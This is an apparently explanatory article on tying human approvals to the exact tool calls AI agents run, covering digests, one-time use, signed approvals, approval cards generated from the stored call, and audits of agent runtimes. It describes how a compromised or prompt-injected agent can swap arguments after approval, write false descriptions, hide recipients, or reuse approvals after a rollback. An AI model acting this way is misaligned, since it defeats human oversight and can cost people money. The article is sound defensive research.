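Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test these ideas. It runs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, and it holds the credentials the tools need.

The agent sends its proposed call to the gateway, which puts it into a standard form and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask for approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an identifier. The person opens an approval page on their own phone, where the gateway shows a card built from the stored call. The agent doesn't receive the card, so it can't pass on an altered version. The person approves with a passkey, a credential on the phone that signs the decision.

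The agent then sends the identifier back. In a single step, the gateway marks the approved record as consumed, so that no other request can use it, and executes the stored call. If the agent also sends arguments that don't match, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. ASU therefore both executes the call from the record and makes the comparison described above.

To measure the effect, the researchers built several approval designs as modes of the same gateway. A script simulated a compromised agent by replacing the approved arguments before execution. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the changed action appeared in a ledger of simulated resources, whatever the agent reported.

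| Approval design | Share of substitution attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval of a run or session, not tied to a call | 100% |
| One-time code, not tied to a call | 100% |
| ASU | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials with a simulated approver that sometimes misses details. Substitution also failed against every other design that bound the approval to the call, including one that showed the card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or signature. This protection therefore came from the binding, and the second device made no difference to it.

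Kodathala and colleagues built the defence they tested, and they simulated the approvers. Using simulated approvers is a smaller weakness here than in a test of whether people notice a suspicious card, because the substitution happens after the decision. A bigger limitation is that the script used one fixed technique in each scenario, so an attacker who adapted to the gateway might find a weakness that the trials missed. Zhu and colleagues provide useful independent support because they tested the same principle in software that other people had written.

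The ASU team also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a model. It proved that, for any number of sessions, ASU executes a call only if the person has already approved that call. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the first passkey.
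- The approval page shows the card that matches the request it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The assumptions about the passkey and the approval page closely match the conditions above that the agent can't answer for the approver and that the card comes from the call that will run.

Tying approvals to calls added little delay. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval, not counting network delays or the person's time. In a separate test with simulated approvers, every design that tied approvals to calls completed all 97 harmless tasks.

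### Harmful proposals

The method preserves a proposal even if it is harmful. If the agent reads the hidden instruction before it proposes the payment, the record contains 2,000 to account-94 from the beginning, and the card accurately shows that amount and account. If the person approves without noticing the problem, the executor pays exactly what they approved, and every check passes.

The rule that blocks an attacker's change also blocks a model from correcting its own mistake. If a model misreads an invoice and later detects the error, it can't change the stored amount. It can only withdraw the request, if the runtime allows that, and propose the right amount for the person to consider.

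## What keeps a stored approval from being altered or reused?

Running the stored call protects the payment only if the record hasn't changed since the person approved it. If someone changes the amount in record 51 from 20 to 2,000, the executor will pay 2,000. If someone submits the same approval again next week, the company will pay vendor-17 twice. The executor therefore has to detect changes to the record and check whether it has already acted on the approval.

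### Canonical form and digest

A digest is a short fingerprint of some data. The usual function for computing one, SHA-256, turns input of any length into 256 bits, which programs normally display as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and the function's designers aimed to make it impractical to find two inputs with the same digest.

The function works on bytes and ignores what they mean, so the runtime has to put the call into canonical form first. Otherwise the same payment would get a different digest if a program reordered its fields or added a space. Kodathala and colleagues use a published scheme for JSON, RFC 8785, which sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and prescribes a single format for numbers. The payment of 20 then looks like this:

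```json
{"args":{"amount":20,"recipient":"vendor-17"},"tool":"transfer"}
```

When the runtime saves the proposal, it also saves the digest of this text, and the person's decision applies to that digest. Suppose someone then changes the amount in the saved session. Before paying, the executor puts the call it has received into canonical form and computes the digest again. The digests in this table are invented and shortened:

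| Call | Canonical form | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | `{"args":{"amount":20,"recipient":"vendor-17"},"tool":"transfer"}` | `7c1e…a904` |
| Received by the executor | `{"args":{"amount":2000,"recipient":"vendor-17"},"tool":"transfer"}` | `e35b…17d2` |

The digests differ, so the executor refuses the call and no money moves. Even a one-character change gives a completely different digest, so the executor can tell that the call changed but not how. An investigator will want to see both versions, so the runtime should log the refused call.

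Sorting fields and fixing number formats doesn't give all equivalent actions the same representation. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer between agents and their tools, defines a canonical form in which equivalent actions are represented identically, whatever framework or protocol they came from. This requires knowing what the arguments mean. The ASU gateway, for example, converts email addresses to lower case, makes file paths absolute and represents a shell command as a list of separate arguments before it computes a digest. It denies any call that contains an argument the tool's schema doesn't list.

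A canonical form can also discard too much, and someone can then change an omitted field without changing the digest. Zhu and colleagues compared two fingerprints in a released package that keeps a ledger of actions. The complete fingerprint distinguished all 15 altered actions from the originals, while the coarser one missed all ten changes to the parts it left out. Developers who are unsure whether a difference matters should preserve it, since a needless refusal makes the approver look again, but a missed change may lose the company the money.

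### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft uses these ideas in its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of controls for AI agents. The design document ADR 0030 specifies the toolkit's approval protocol. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the protocol ties each approval to a digest of the whole action in the RFC 8785 format and uses up the approval when the action runs. If validation doesn't succeed, the protocol blocks the action. Its log is hash-chained, so each entry depends on the digest of the one before it, and editing an old entry breaks the chain. Output from a language model can't count as a human approval.

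The researchers attacked the toolkit's code and found it the strongest outside design they tested. When they changed the arguments after approval, the toolkit reported a mismatch and ran nothing. Hiding an extra recipient in an unexpected field also changed the digest. Each approval worked only once.

The researchers found that the code follows Python's conventions instead of RFC 8785 when it formats numbers with a decimal point. For example, Python writes 20.0 where the standard calls for 20. Three of the five sample numbers they tried would have a different digest in a checking program written in another language. Such a program would refuse a payment that the person had approved, but the mismatch would not lead it to accept one they hadn't. This is the safer way to fail, although a team that keeps seeing valid payments refused may be tempted to loosen the check. Storing money as text or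 as a whole number of cents avoids the problem.

ADR 0030 leaves the location of the approval and the look of the card up to the application. It doesn't require the approver to sign anything, so trusting the approval requires trusting the system that stores it.

### Why an identifier or an "approved" mark is not enough

Record 51 keeps the same identifier after someone edits the amount, and marking a run "approved" doesn't specify any call. Zhu and colleagues point out that software can confirm that an approval exists, its identifier matches and the arguments fit the schema without establishing which action will run.

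One-time codes have the same weakness. The code in an authenticator app typically depends on a shared secret and the time, so it works for any payment made in the next half minute or so. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 addresses this by requiring payment codes to be tied to the amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking.

A bank can meet this requirement by including the amount and payee in the calculation that produces the code. When the transfer is about to run, the bank repeats the calculation with the details it is about to use. If the amount and payee have changed to 2,000 and account-94, the result no longer matches the code the payer entered. A digest in an approval record can be used in the same way to detect a change to any argument of an agent's tool call.

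### What the record has to contain

The record in the earlier sketch contained the tool's name, its arguments and a status. That is enough to run the right call, but not to establish who may use the approval, when, or how often. A fuller record for the payment would look like this:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `transfer` | Using the approval for a different function |
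| All arguments | 20, vendor-17 | Changing the amount, recipient or any other value |
| Requester | The purchasing agent | Approving one's own request |
| Approver | The finance manager | A decision by someone without the authority |
| Session | Session 8 | Using the approval in another conversation |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after the request | Running a stale approval |
| One-time number | A long random value | Passing off an old approval as a new one |
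| Status | Approved, not yet used | Paying twice |

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard format for records of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. Under the proposal, whoever initiates an action may not approve it, and a policy can require several approvers. In the draft's example, a $2.4 million wire transfer needs two. Each approver's record includes a random value shared by everyone approving that attempt, which stops someone from combining one manager's approval of an abandoned attempt with another manager's approval of a later one. The record also specifies which service may act on the approval and which version of the company's policy applied.

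The one-time number distinguishes approvals for otherwise identical actions. Suppose the company pays 20 to vendor-17 every month. The January and February calls have the same canonical form and therefore the same digest, so without something unique in the record, January's approval would also match February's payment. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits and doesn't accept a timestamp as a substitute. A record ID can serve the same purpose if the server generates a new one for each request and the approval covers it.

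Schrock's example and a sample in UT Austin's course slides both use a 15-minute expiry. In Schrock's example, the 15 minutes start at the request, so they have to cover both the person's decision and the execution. That is too short for an expense claim that may wait days for a manager. For such a claim, a developer could set two deadlines, a long one for the decision and a short one for making the payment once it is approved.

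A digest of the call alone doesn't protect the approval record's other fields. Someone who can't alter the amount might still extend the expiry or substitute a different approver. To prevent this, Schrock computes a second digest over the whole record, including the first digest, and has the approver sign the second one.

Digests don't hide the arguments, because anyone who suspects that the payment was 20 to vendor-17 can compute the digest and see whether it matches. For sensitive values such as account numbers, Schrock allows the record to contain a digest made with added random data, as long as the executor can recompute it.

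The runtime must also save the decision before it runs the tool. According to *ADR-132* (2026), a bug in agent software for TYPO3, a content management system, meant this didn't always happen. The function that recorded an approval caught every error, logged a warning and returned as usual, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. The developers also found that, on the same path, their code checked a digest of what the person had reviewed in one interface, but another interface didn't supply the digest. A check in the executor would apply to both interfaces.

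### Checking and marking as used in one step

Suppose a user clicks twice, or the network delivers a message twice, and two requests to run record 51 arrive almost together. If the executor reads the status and updates it in separate steps, both requests can read "approved" before either changes it to "used". Each then pays vendor-17. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in the record's status.

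The executor can close it by asking the database to check and update the status as one indivisible operation:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = 51
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND digest = :digest_of_call
  AND expires_at > now();
```

The database returns the number of records it changed. The first request changes one record, so the executor makes the payment. The second changes none, because the record is no longer "approved", and the executor stops. The same statement checks the digest and the expiry, so neither can change between the check and the update.

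All the servers that might run the payment have to use the same database to record whether an approval has been used. If two servers keep separate copies of the record, each can accept the approval once. Schrock makes the same point about signed approvals that a service verifies offline. Even if the signature is valid, the service can't tell whether another service has already acted on the approval.

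If the executor pays before it marks the approval as used, a crash between the two steps means that a retry will pay again. Updating the record first prevents this, but a crash before payment then leaves the approval marked as used and the vendor unpaid. For payments, the second outcome is preferable because someone can check with the bank and request a new approval if necessary.

An approval's status also has to show whether someone has withdrawn it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a 2024 security advisory for Jenkins, a widely used tool for building software, about a plugin that let people rebuild a run after its script approval had been revoked. The executor has to check the current status each time it runs an action, including when it rebuilds an old run.

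### Rolling back a run can restore a used approval

In their audit of ten agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether an action could run twice on one approval. They tried repeating the same call, using its approval for another call, and restoring an earlier state of the run before resuming it.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit, Agno and Pydantic AI all executed an approved action a second time after a rollback. These runtimes record in the run's state that an approval has been used, so an earlier copy of that state contains the approval but no sign that the action has already run. The approval itself has no one-time number or expiry that would let the runtime detect the reuse.

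OpenAI's library is on this list even though it passed the test for changed arguments. The second payment has the same vendor and amount as the first, so comparing arguments doesn't detect the duplicate. Agno 3.1.3 no longer runs a call twice when someone simply repeats it, but it still ran one a second time after a rollback.

Two approval mechanisms, CrewAI's pre-tool hook and AutoGen's code approval, passed. Both require a new approval from the person for every call, so there is no earlier approval to reuse.

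Developers may roll back a run for ordinary reasons, such as retrying after an error, so a duplicate payment can happen without an attacker. Storing the list of used approvals somewhere the rollback doesn't reach prevents this. Restoring the whole database from a backup would still bring back approvals that the company had already used, but a short expiry limits how many would work.

### Three ways to protect the record

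The simplest protection is to store approvals in a database that the agent can't write to. If only the approval service and the executor have write access, nothing else can change the call, its digest or its status. This works only if the developer keeps the database credentials away from the agent's tools and other services, and if the administrators are honest. The company operating the system can rely on such a record, but an outside auditor has to trust that the company hasn't edited it.

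When the record has to pass through a browser, the server can protect it with a keyed signature, a code that it computes from the record and a secret key and checks when the record comes back. The experimental signed approvals in Vercel's AI SDK work this way. According to AI SDK, the signature covers the tool's name, the call ID and the arguments, and the server also rejects an approval that has no signature. All servers handling the application's requests need the same secret, because one may sign the request and another may check it. If the developer never configures a secret, approvals work as they did before the feature existed, so there is no signature check that could fail and alert the developer.

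Zhu and colleagues found that all 15 altered calls ran without the signing secret configured, and none ran with it. However, replaying a signed approval worked in all five attempts, because a replayed approval is unaltered and its signature is still valid. To prevent reuse, the server must at least keep a record of which approvals it has already used.

The AI SDK server signs its approval request before anyone answers it. A valid signature therefore shows that the server requested approval for this payment, but the client still supplies the answer. If a manager has to approve a request from the person using the browser, the server must separately verify that the manager gave the answer.

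A keyed signature also can't settle a dispute between the company and an auditor, a bank or the approver, because anyone who can check the signature has the secret key and could have produced it.

With a passkey, the approver's device signs the decision using a private key that the server doesn't have. The matching public key can verify the signature but can't create one. The ASU gateway sends the approver's phone a challenge to sign, computed from the digest, the approval's ID and a one-time number. The gateway puts these values into a JSON object with named fields before computing the challenge. Joining them end to end would be ambiguous, because ID 51 with number 2 and ID 5 with number 12 would both become 512.

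An auditor can check a signed approval years later without access to the company's systems. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and judged that none produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. Most store an approval as a yes or a flag in the run's state.

The auditor still has to trust whoever registered the key to a particular person. Schrock leaves that registration to a directory of approvers outside the signature format, and lists things a signed receipt can't prove on its own, including whether the approver understood the action, whether the key is still valid today and whether the action ever ran. A phone also doesn't display the challenge it signs, so the person sees only what the approval page shows.

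| Protection | What an attacker must not control | Who can rely on it | Does it prevent a second use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database closed to the agent | Write access to the database | The company operating it | Yes, with an indivisible check and update |
| Keyed signature | The secret key | Anyone trusted with the key | No |
| Passkey signature | The approver's device, the registration of its key and the approval page | Anyone with the public key | No |

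Both kinds of signature let the executor detect altered arguments even if someone can write to the database. Neither protects the approval's status, because that person could change "used" back to "approved" and the signature would still match. A developer who wants each approval to work only once therefore needs a protected database. It makes sense to start there, add a keyed signature if the record travels through a client, and use passkeys when someone outside the company may need proof or when an attacker might take over the machine the agent runs on.

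### Records rebuilt after a reload

The call can still change after the executor has read an intact record. Before calling the tool, the software may load a saved file, extract the call from a message history, match its fields to a function's parameters and look up further values. Zhu and colleagues call their requirement that only authorised actions run "reconstruction-stable authorisation" because it must hold through all these steps.

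In one example, a workflow pauses for review. When it resumes, it reloads the workflow file, then looks up the target, content and operation through a reference that someone could have changed. All four values need protection. If only the workflow file is frozen, it can pass its check while the target, content or operation has changed.

The researchers tested this reasoning on the four controlled designs in which they had tried a final check. In two of them, the action could change at one step after approval. In the other two, which rebuilt the action from a transcript or reloaded a workflow, it could also change at a later step. The researchers applied seven protections to each design, for a total of 28 combinations. Their analysis program predicted from each design's structure whether the protection would hold, and a separate program then tried to run changed actions. All 28 predictions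 were right, and where a protection failed, the analysis had also identified the steps where the action could still change.

| Protection | Designs in which it stopped every changed action |
|---|---|
| Matching the approval's identifier only | 0 of 4 |
| Final check, but the action can still change before use | 0 of 4 |
| Check at the first step that accepts the action | 2 of 4 |
| Freezing the first input | 2 of 4 |
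| Freezing all inputs | 4 of 4 |
| Final check and use as one indivisible step | 4 of 4 |
| Check at the first step plus a final check | 4 of 4 |

A developer could test an early check in a simple application and reasonably conclude that it works, then lose the protection when someone adds another lookup after the check.

The researchers wrote all four designs themselves and described them to the analysis program, so the 28 results aren't a sample of 28 products. They do show that knowing which fields a program checks isn't enough. The researchers also arranged eight further cases in pairs with identical fields and checks but opposite outcomes. A rule based on the checks alone was right in four of the eight. The full analysis was right in all eight, as was a version built from CodeQL, an existing code-analysis tool, once it had the same information about what the approval covered.

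Applying the method to real software takes human work. On four released packages, automatic tools found at most 27 of the 35 steps at which the software rebuilds an action. Two analysts who reviewed the packages independently needed a median of 63 minutes per package, and both concluded that they could validate the description of only one of the four. When the researchers altered six facts in the description one at a time, three of the changes led the program to classify an unsafe design as safe.

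Reconstruction-stable authorisation requires the action that runs to match the one the person approved, but it doesn't limit how many times that action runs. Paying vendor-17 the approved 20 twice satisfies it, because both payments match the approval. Zhu and colleagues treat expiry and reuse as a separate requirement, so a system has to meet both requirements.

### What the Tamarin proofs establish

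Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to prove several properties of the ASU gateway against an agent that chooses every tool call and sees everything the gateway returns to it. The properties depend on different combinations of the three assumptions given earlier, which concern the person's reliance on the card, the registration of the first passkey and the honesty of the approval page.

| Property | Assumptions it needs |
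|---|---|
| The gateway runs an approval at most once | None of the three |
| The approver's phone signed the call that runs | Passkey registration |
| An outsider can verify what the phone signed | Passkey registration |
| The person approved the call that runs | All three |

An outsider can therefore determine what the phone signed even if the approval page was misleading. To conclude that the person agreed to the payment, the outsider must also trust the page and assume that the person relied on the card.

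The researchers also analysed versions of the design with one part removed or replaced. Without the step that marks approvals as used, an approval could be used more than once, but every other property held. Replacing the passkey with a shared secret removed only the ability to prove an approval to an outsider. An approval not tied to a call could still be limited to one use, but it no longer determined which action ran. A developer therefore can't assume that a design with one of these protections has the others.

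Tamarin checked a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes that no two calls share a digest and that different calls produce different cards, which the researchers checked with automated tests. It leaves out expiry times. It also treats the gateway and its database as trusted, so the proof that each approval works only once doesn't cover an administrator who restores an old backup containing approvals the gateway has since used.

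## Does the approval card show what will run?

The person approving an action reads only the approval card, but the executor follows the approval record. If the two differ, the company can lose money even when the record is intact, unused and tied to a single call.

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin to analyse a design in which the agent writes the card but the approver's phone still signs the digest of the stored call. Tamarin found an attack in which the text on the screen described a different call from the one the phone signed, so the person had never agreed to the signed call.

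### Three ways a card can mislead

One reason an approval card may not match what runs is that the agent writes the description. The request may consist of a sentence from the model, such as "Paying this month's invoice from vendor-17". The model generates both the sentence and the call, so a prompt injection that changes the call can also change the sentence. The model may also misdescribe its action without any attacker.

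A card can also leave out arguments that could change the person's decision. A card for an email might show the main recipient and the subject but not the blind-copied recipients. This can happen by accident, for example when a developer adds an argument to a tool and forgets to add it to the card.

Even a complete card can mislead because of how its characters appear on screen. Some characters are invisible, some change the direction of the text, and some letters from other alphabets look like Latin ones. If the software displays values without checking for these characters, part of an argument may be hidden or look like something else.

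If the card is generated from the stored call, the agent no longer writes the description, but the card can still omit a recipient or display a web address misleadingly, and those faults need separate fixes. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx reported misleading approval dialogs in two coding assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic classified the reports as informational and Microsoft closed its report without a fix.

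### What you see is what you sign

Researchers on digital signatures met the same problem more than two decades ago. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads what a program displays from those bytes. If the two differ, the signature is still valid, even though the signer never saw what they agreed to. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies a principle from that field, "what you see is what you sign", to agent approvals. It cites a 2002 paper by Kain, Smith and Asokan on signed documents with a misleading display, and a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh on a method for ensuring that the display matches what is signed.

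The usual remedy is a trusted path, a channel between trusted code and the person in which no untrusted program can change what is displayed or respond in the person's place. A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, can provide one by sending transaction details from a protected chip to its own screen. Software on the attached computer then can't alter what the screen shows.

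In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion after its signers relied on a web page that attackers had altered, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit kept the money in a Safe{Wallet} account, which required at least three people to approve each transaction. Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to enter Safe's systems. The altered page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the signers' devices received a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the account.

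The devices gave the signers another chance to notice the change, though a poor one. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, some hardware wallets can display the details of such a request, while others ask the user to sign without seeing them. Even on a device that displayed them, the important part was a string of encoded data, and the altered request looked much like the original. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January.

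The signatures matched the transaction that ran, so binding didn't prevent the theft. Requiring several signers also gave little protection, because they all relied on the same page. Safe has since added a check that rejects a proposed transaction if its signature doesn't match. But Rivas and colleagues point out that attackers who control the page's code can also change what the signers see. They suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet contract, limited to the transfers it needed, because devices can display those transfers in readable form.

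In a hardware wallet, the protected chip is trusted and the attacker controls the software around it. But when an agent writes its own approval request, Weng observes that the component describing the action is the one under attack. The approval card therefore has to come from code outside the agent.

### A blind copy on two cards

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email. The user asks the agent to send report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject "Weekly report". The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to collector@example.test and describes the email accurately except for that copy.

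| | Agent's description | Card generated from the stored call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in the headline | boss@example.test | boss@example.test and collector@example.test |
| Blind copy | Not mentioned | collector@example.test |
| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report |
| Warning | None | Two recipients |
| Agent's own text | The whole description | In a box marked as untrusted |
| Decisions by 15 language models | All approved | All refused |

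One of the models approved the agent's description, giving the reason "The action matches the user's request exactly", but refused the generated card because the user had never asked for the second recipient. Reading the agent's description more carefully would not have helped, since the agent could have written the same description for a harmless email.

### Rules for generating the card

To generate a card, trusted code loads the stored call, looks up the type of each argument in the tool's schema and arranges the values under fixed labels. The ASU gateway follows six rules when it does this:

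| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Show each value's type and put text in quotation marks | The logical value true and the word "true" would otherwise look the same |
| Replace unusual characters with visible codes, reduce runs of blanks to a marker with a count, and shorten long values, with a warning and a button to expand them | Part of a value could otherwise be invisible or off the screen |
| Put argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with the prefix "arg." | A name could otherwise look like one of the card's own labels |
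| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and check each for a first-time recipient | An extra recipient could otherwise sit in a field that the person doesn't read |
| Flag any command that passes program code directly to an interpreter | The name of the command doesn't tell the person what the code will do |
| Label the agent's explanation as untrusted and keep it closed until the person opens it | The person should decide from the call, and the explanation may be false |

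Showing types helps meet the broader requirement that two different calls never produce the same card. If two calls could share a card, a person might read it as a harmless payment and approve a harmful one. An automated test checks that calls with different digests have different cards.

Shortening long values keeps a 40-page document from overwhelming the recipient, but a recipient who doesn't expand the text may miss a harmful line. With the warning, they at least know there is more to read.

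Developers usually have to build such a card themselves. In the researchers' judgement, every audited runtime with structured arguments leaves the card's design to developers. Only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length.

### Testing the card against false descriptions

To measure how much a generated card helps, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which an attacker tries to plant a second task. They replayed the benchmark's known tool calls through the gateway instead of running a live model, and inserted the attacker's calls just before the last consequential call of the user's task. This gave 609 pairs of user and attacker tasks. In each pair, the agent described the attacker's call as the one the user expected.

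The results depended on what the simulated approver read:

| Simulated approver | Agent-written card | Generated card with the agent's explanation | Generated card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what the card shows with the task | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% | 3% |
| Trusts the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions such as fetching a web page, which the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval. The approver in the first row compares the whole card with a perfect version of the expected one, so no real person would do as well. The figure is also less precise than 609 replays suggest, because they reuse only 26 attacker tasks. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 11%.

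The generated card did not protect the approver who trusted the agent's text, because this approver didn't use the correct arguments shown on the screen. Removing the agent's explanation reduced successful attacks from 54% to 5%. An explanation can help a person understand why the agent proposed an action, but removing it seems reasonable for payments to new recipients.

The researchers also tried a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank might, although the gateway still bound every argument. Here the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated approver read the prominent fields and sometimes missed a difference. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card left out an email's subject, body and extra recipients, all of which can be harmful.

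In the runs with false descriptions, however, the approver who trusted the agent's text let through 18% of attacks with the short card and 54% with the full one, because the short card contained no text from the agent. A card can leave out the agent's text and still show all the arguments, and the results favour doing both.

Drawing the full card on the agent's own machine worked as well as drawing it on a phone in every AgentDojo test. But none of the experiments tampered with the machine's display, which is how the attackers deceived Bybit's signers.

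### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, as Claude Code does in its auto mode. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in this role. Each model received the user's original request and one proposed action, which it had to approve or deny. The test set contained 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. The models saw each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the generated card with the explanation, and the card without the explanation. Each model did four runs, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

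| | Agent's description | Generated card with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |
| Lowest and highest model | 0% and 0% | 0% and 39% |

Every model caught more attacks with the generated card. The improvement was largest where the description contained no trace of the attack. Models that read only the description missed every case of hidden extra recipients, false descriptions and text pushed out of view, but caught them all with the card. They caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike letters even from the description, because the agent had repeated the address there. With the card, the models did worst on changes in plain sight, catching 88%, where some accepted a wrong account number or address if it looked plausible.

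The test's design caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled the body of every message or upload with a placeholder such as `<report placeholder>`, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Several models reasonably objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Of the 103 refusals, 88 were for this reason, and without them the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The other 15 all concerned one payment whose memo referred to an earlier credit that the user hadn't mentioned.

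The placeholder could also have inflated the number of attacks caught, if models had refused because of it. The researchers found that models mentioned it in only 81 of the 1,348 attacks they refused, and counting all 81 as misses would still leave the catch rate at 92%. Even with real messages, though, a card that shows more would give the approver more to object to. Developers need to display a message's body in the form the approver expects, or harmless requests will fail.

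Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of these models. Unlike the simulated approver who trusted the agent's text, they seem to have relied on the card's other fields when they had them. Neither result establishes how people behave. The evidence from human reviewers is more limited, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) associates an interface tied to the exact action with fewer unsafe approvals than a log of the same evidence. The differences in approval rates were uncertain.

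### Cards in two agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool server ask the user a question through the application. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) specifies that the server supplies a message explaining why it is asking, and that the user can accept, decline or cancel. The application must make clear which server is asking. But the format doesn't tie the message to an action, so an "accept" means only that the user agreed to what the server wrote.

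Kodathala and colleagues tested elicitation in the protocol's Python library, which had passed their audit for binding. The library forwarded the server's messages to the application unchanged, including invisible characters and text that imitated trusted labels. In one test, a tool sent identical messages for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, so the user could not tell them apart. Both payments went through after an "accept". Keeping the arguments on the server protects them from the client, but the person then depends on the server to describe them.

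The protocol forbids servers from asking for passwords or payment credentials in an ordinary form. They must send the user to a web page instead, and the application must show the page's domain and get the user's consent before opening it. This keeps the credentials away from the application, but the user still has to trust whoever runs the page to describe the action correctly. An application that works with untrusted servers can build its own approval card from the arguments it sent in the tool call.

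In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. A shopping agent assembles the mandate and gets the signature through what the specification calls a "Trusted Surface". Validation must happen in deterministic code, even when an AI agent fills the validating role.

The protocol's checks rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to get around a mandate's payee, currency or amount. But the protocol's sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signed mandate uses an identifier for the payee. Two payees with the same name would look the same on the card, and the sample code doesn't limit the name's length or reveal invisible characters. Developers who start from the sample need to fix these weaknesses themselves. Adding the identifier to the card would distinguish the two payees, but a warning that the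 company has never paid that payee before would probably mean more to the person reading it.

### Commands that software cannot explain

A generated card works well when the arguments are easy to understand, such as an amount and a recipient. Shell commands are harder because they may contain encoded text or run a script whose contents don't appear in the command. Even if the card shows an exact copy of the command, the person may not be able to tell what it will do.

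Weng addresses such commands with a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

- Trusted software generates the card from the real action, not from the agent's description.
- The card shows the facts that matter for security, such as network connections, access to credentials and irreversible deletion.
- The card and the person's answer travel through a channel that the agent can't draw on or answer.
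- Only the action on the card can run under the approval.

No program can work out what every command will do, so a real system can't fully meet the condition about security facts. Weng therefore proposes a weaker version, in which the software shows every fact it can reliably extract and labels an action "uninspectable" or high-risk if it can't classify it. The person may have to decide without a full explanation, but the card never presents an unexplained action as safe.

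Weng built a prototype that decodes hidden text, reads the scripts that a command runs and tracks where files came from. In one example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the card shows a warning that the command will run code from the internet. The prototype doesn't interrupt the person for commands it classifies as harmless, so a dangerous command that it misclassifies runs without a warning.

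To find out how often this happens, Weng ran the prototype on two public collections of commands written by other people. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of normal use.

| Collection | Commands | Marked uninspectable | Passed without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins, misuse | 1,330 | 60% | 10% |
| tldr-pages, normal use | 28,798 | 87% | 4% |

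The prototype identified a specific danger in most of the remaining commands in GTFOBins, about 30% of the total, which brought the share of misuse it flagged to 90%. All the misuse it did not flag used programs on its list of trusted tools. Most of the normal commands it marked uninspectable were marked that way because their programs weren't on the list. Adding programs to the list would reduce unnecessary prompts but let more misuse through, and removing them would do the reverse. Weng concludes that software that examines only the action as it leaves the agent can't avoid this trade-off.

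The results from the public collections are more reliable than those from Weng's own test cases, because an earlier version of the prototype let no attacks through on Weng's cases but missed common kinds of misuse. The public results cover only the analysis of commands. Weng assumes that a trusted path exists and that every action passes through the software, and did not test the prototype with a commercial agent. The tests also did not measure whether people understand the card.

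If the software marks 87% of ordinary commands as uninspectable, the label does little to help a person spot the dangerous ones. Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent narrow tools instead of a shell. Software can show every argument of a `transfer` call in terms an accountant understands, much as a simpler wallet contract could have given Bybit's signers a request they could read.

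## Can unchanged arguments still have a different effect?

On a Friday afternoon, an agent that maintains a customer database proposes to delete all inactive accounts:

```json
{"args":{"status":"inactive"},"tool":"delete_accounts"}
```

The application finds 12 matching accounts and lists them on the approval card. An administrator reads the list and approves. The executor runs large deletions on Sunday nights. On Saturday, a colleague changes the company's definition of an inactive account from two years without a login to 90 days. On Sunday, the executor loads the stored call, confirms that its digest matches the approved one, and deletes 340 accounts.

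Nobody altered the arguments or reused the approval, and the card was accurate on Friday. But "inactive" describes the accounts to delete without listing them, and the database determines which accounts match when the call runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this problem "stale consent".

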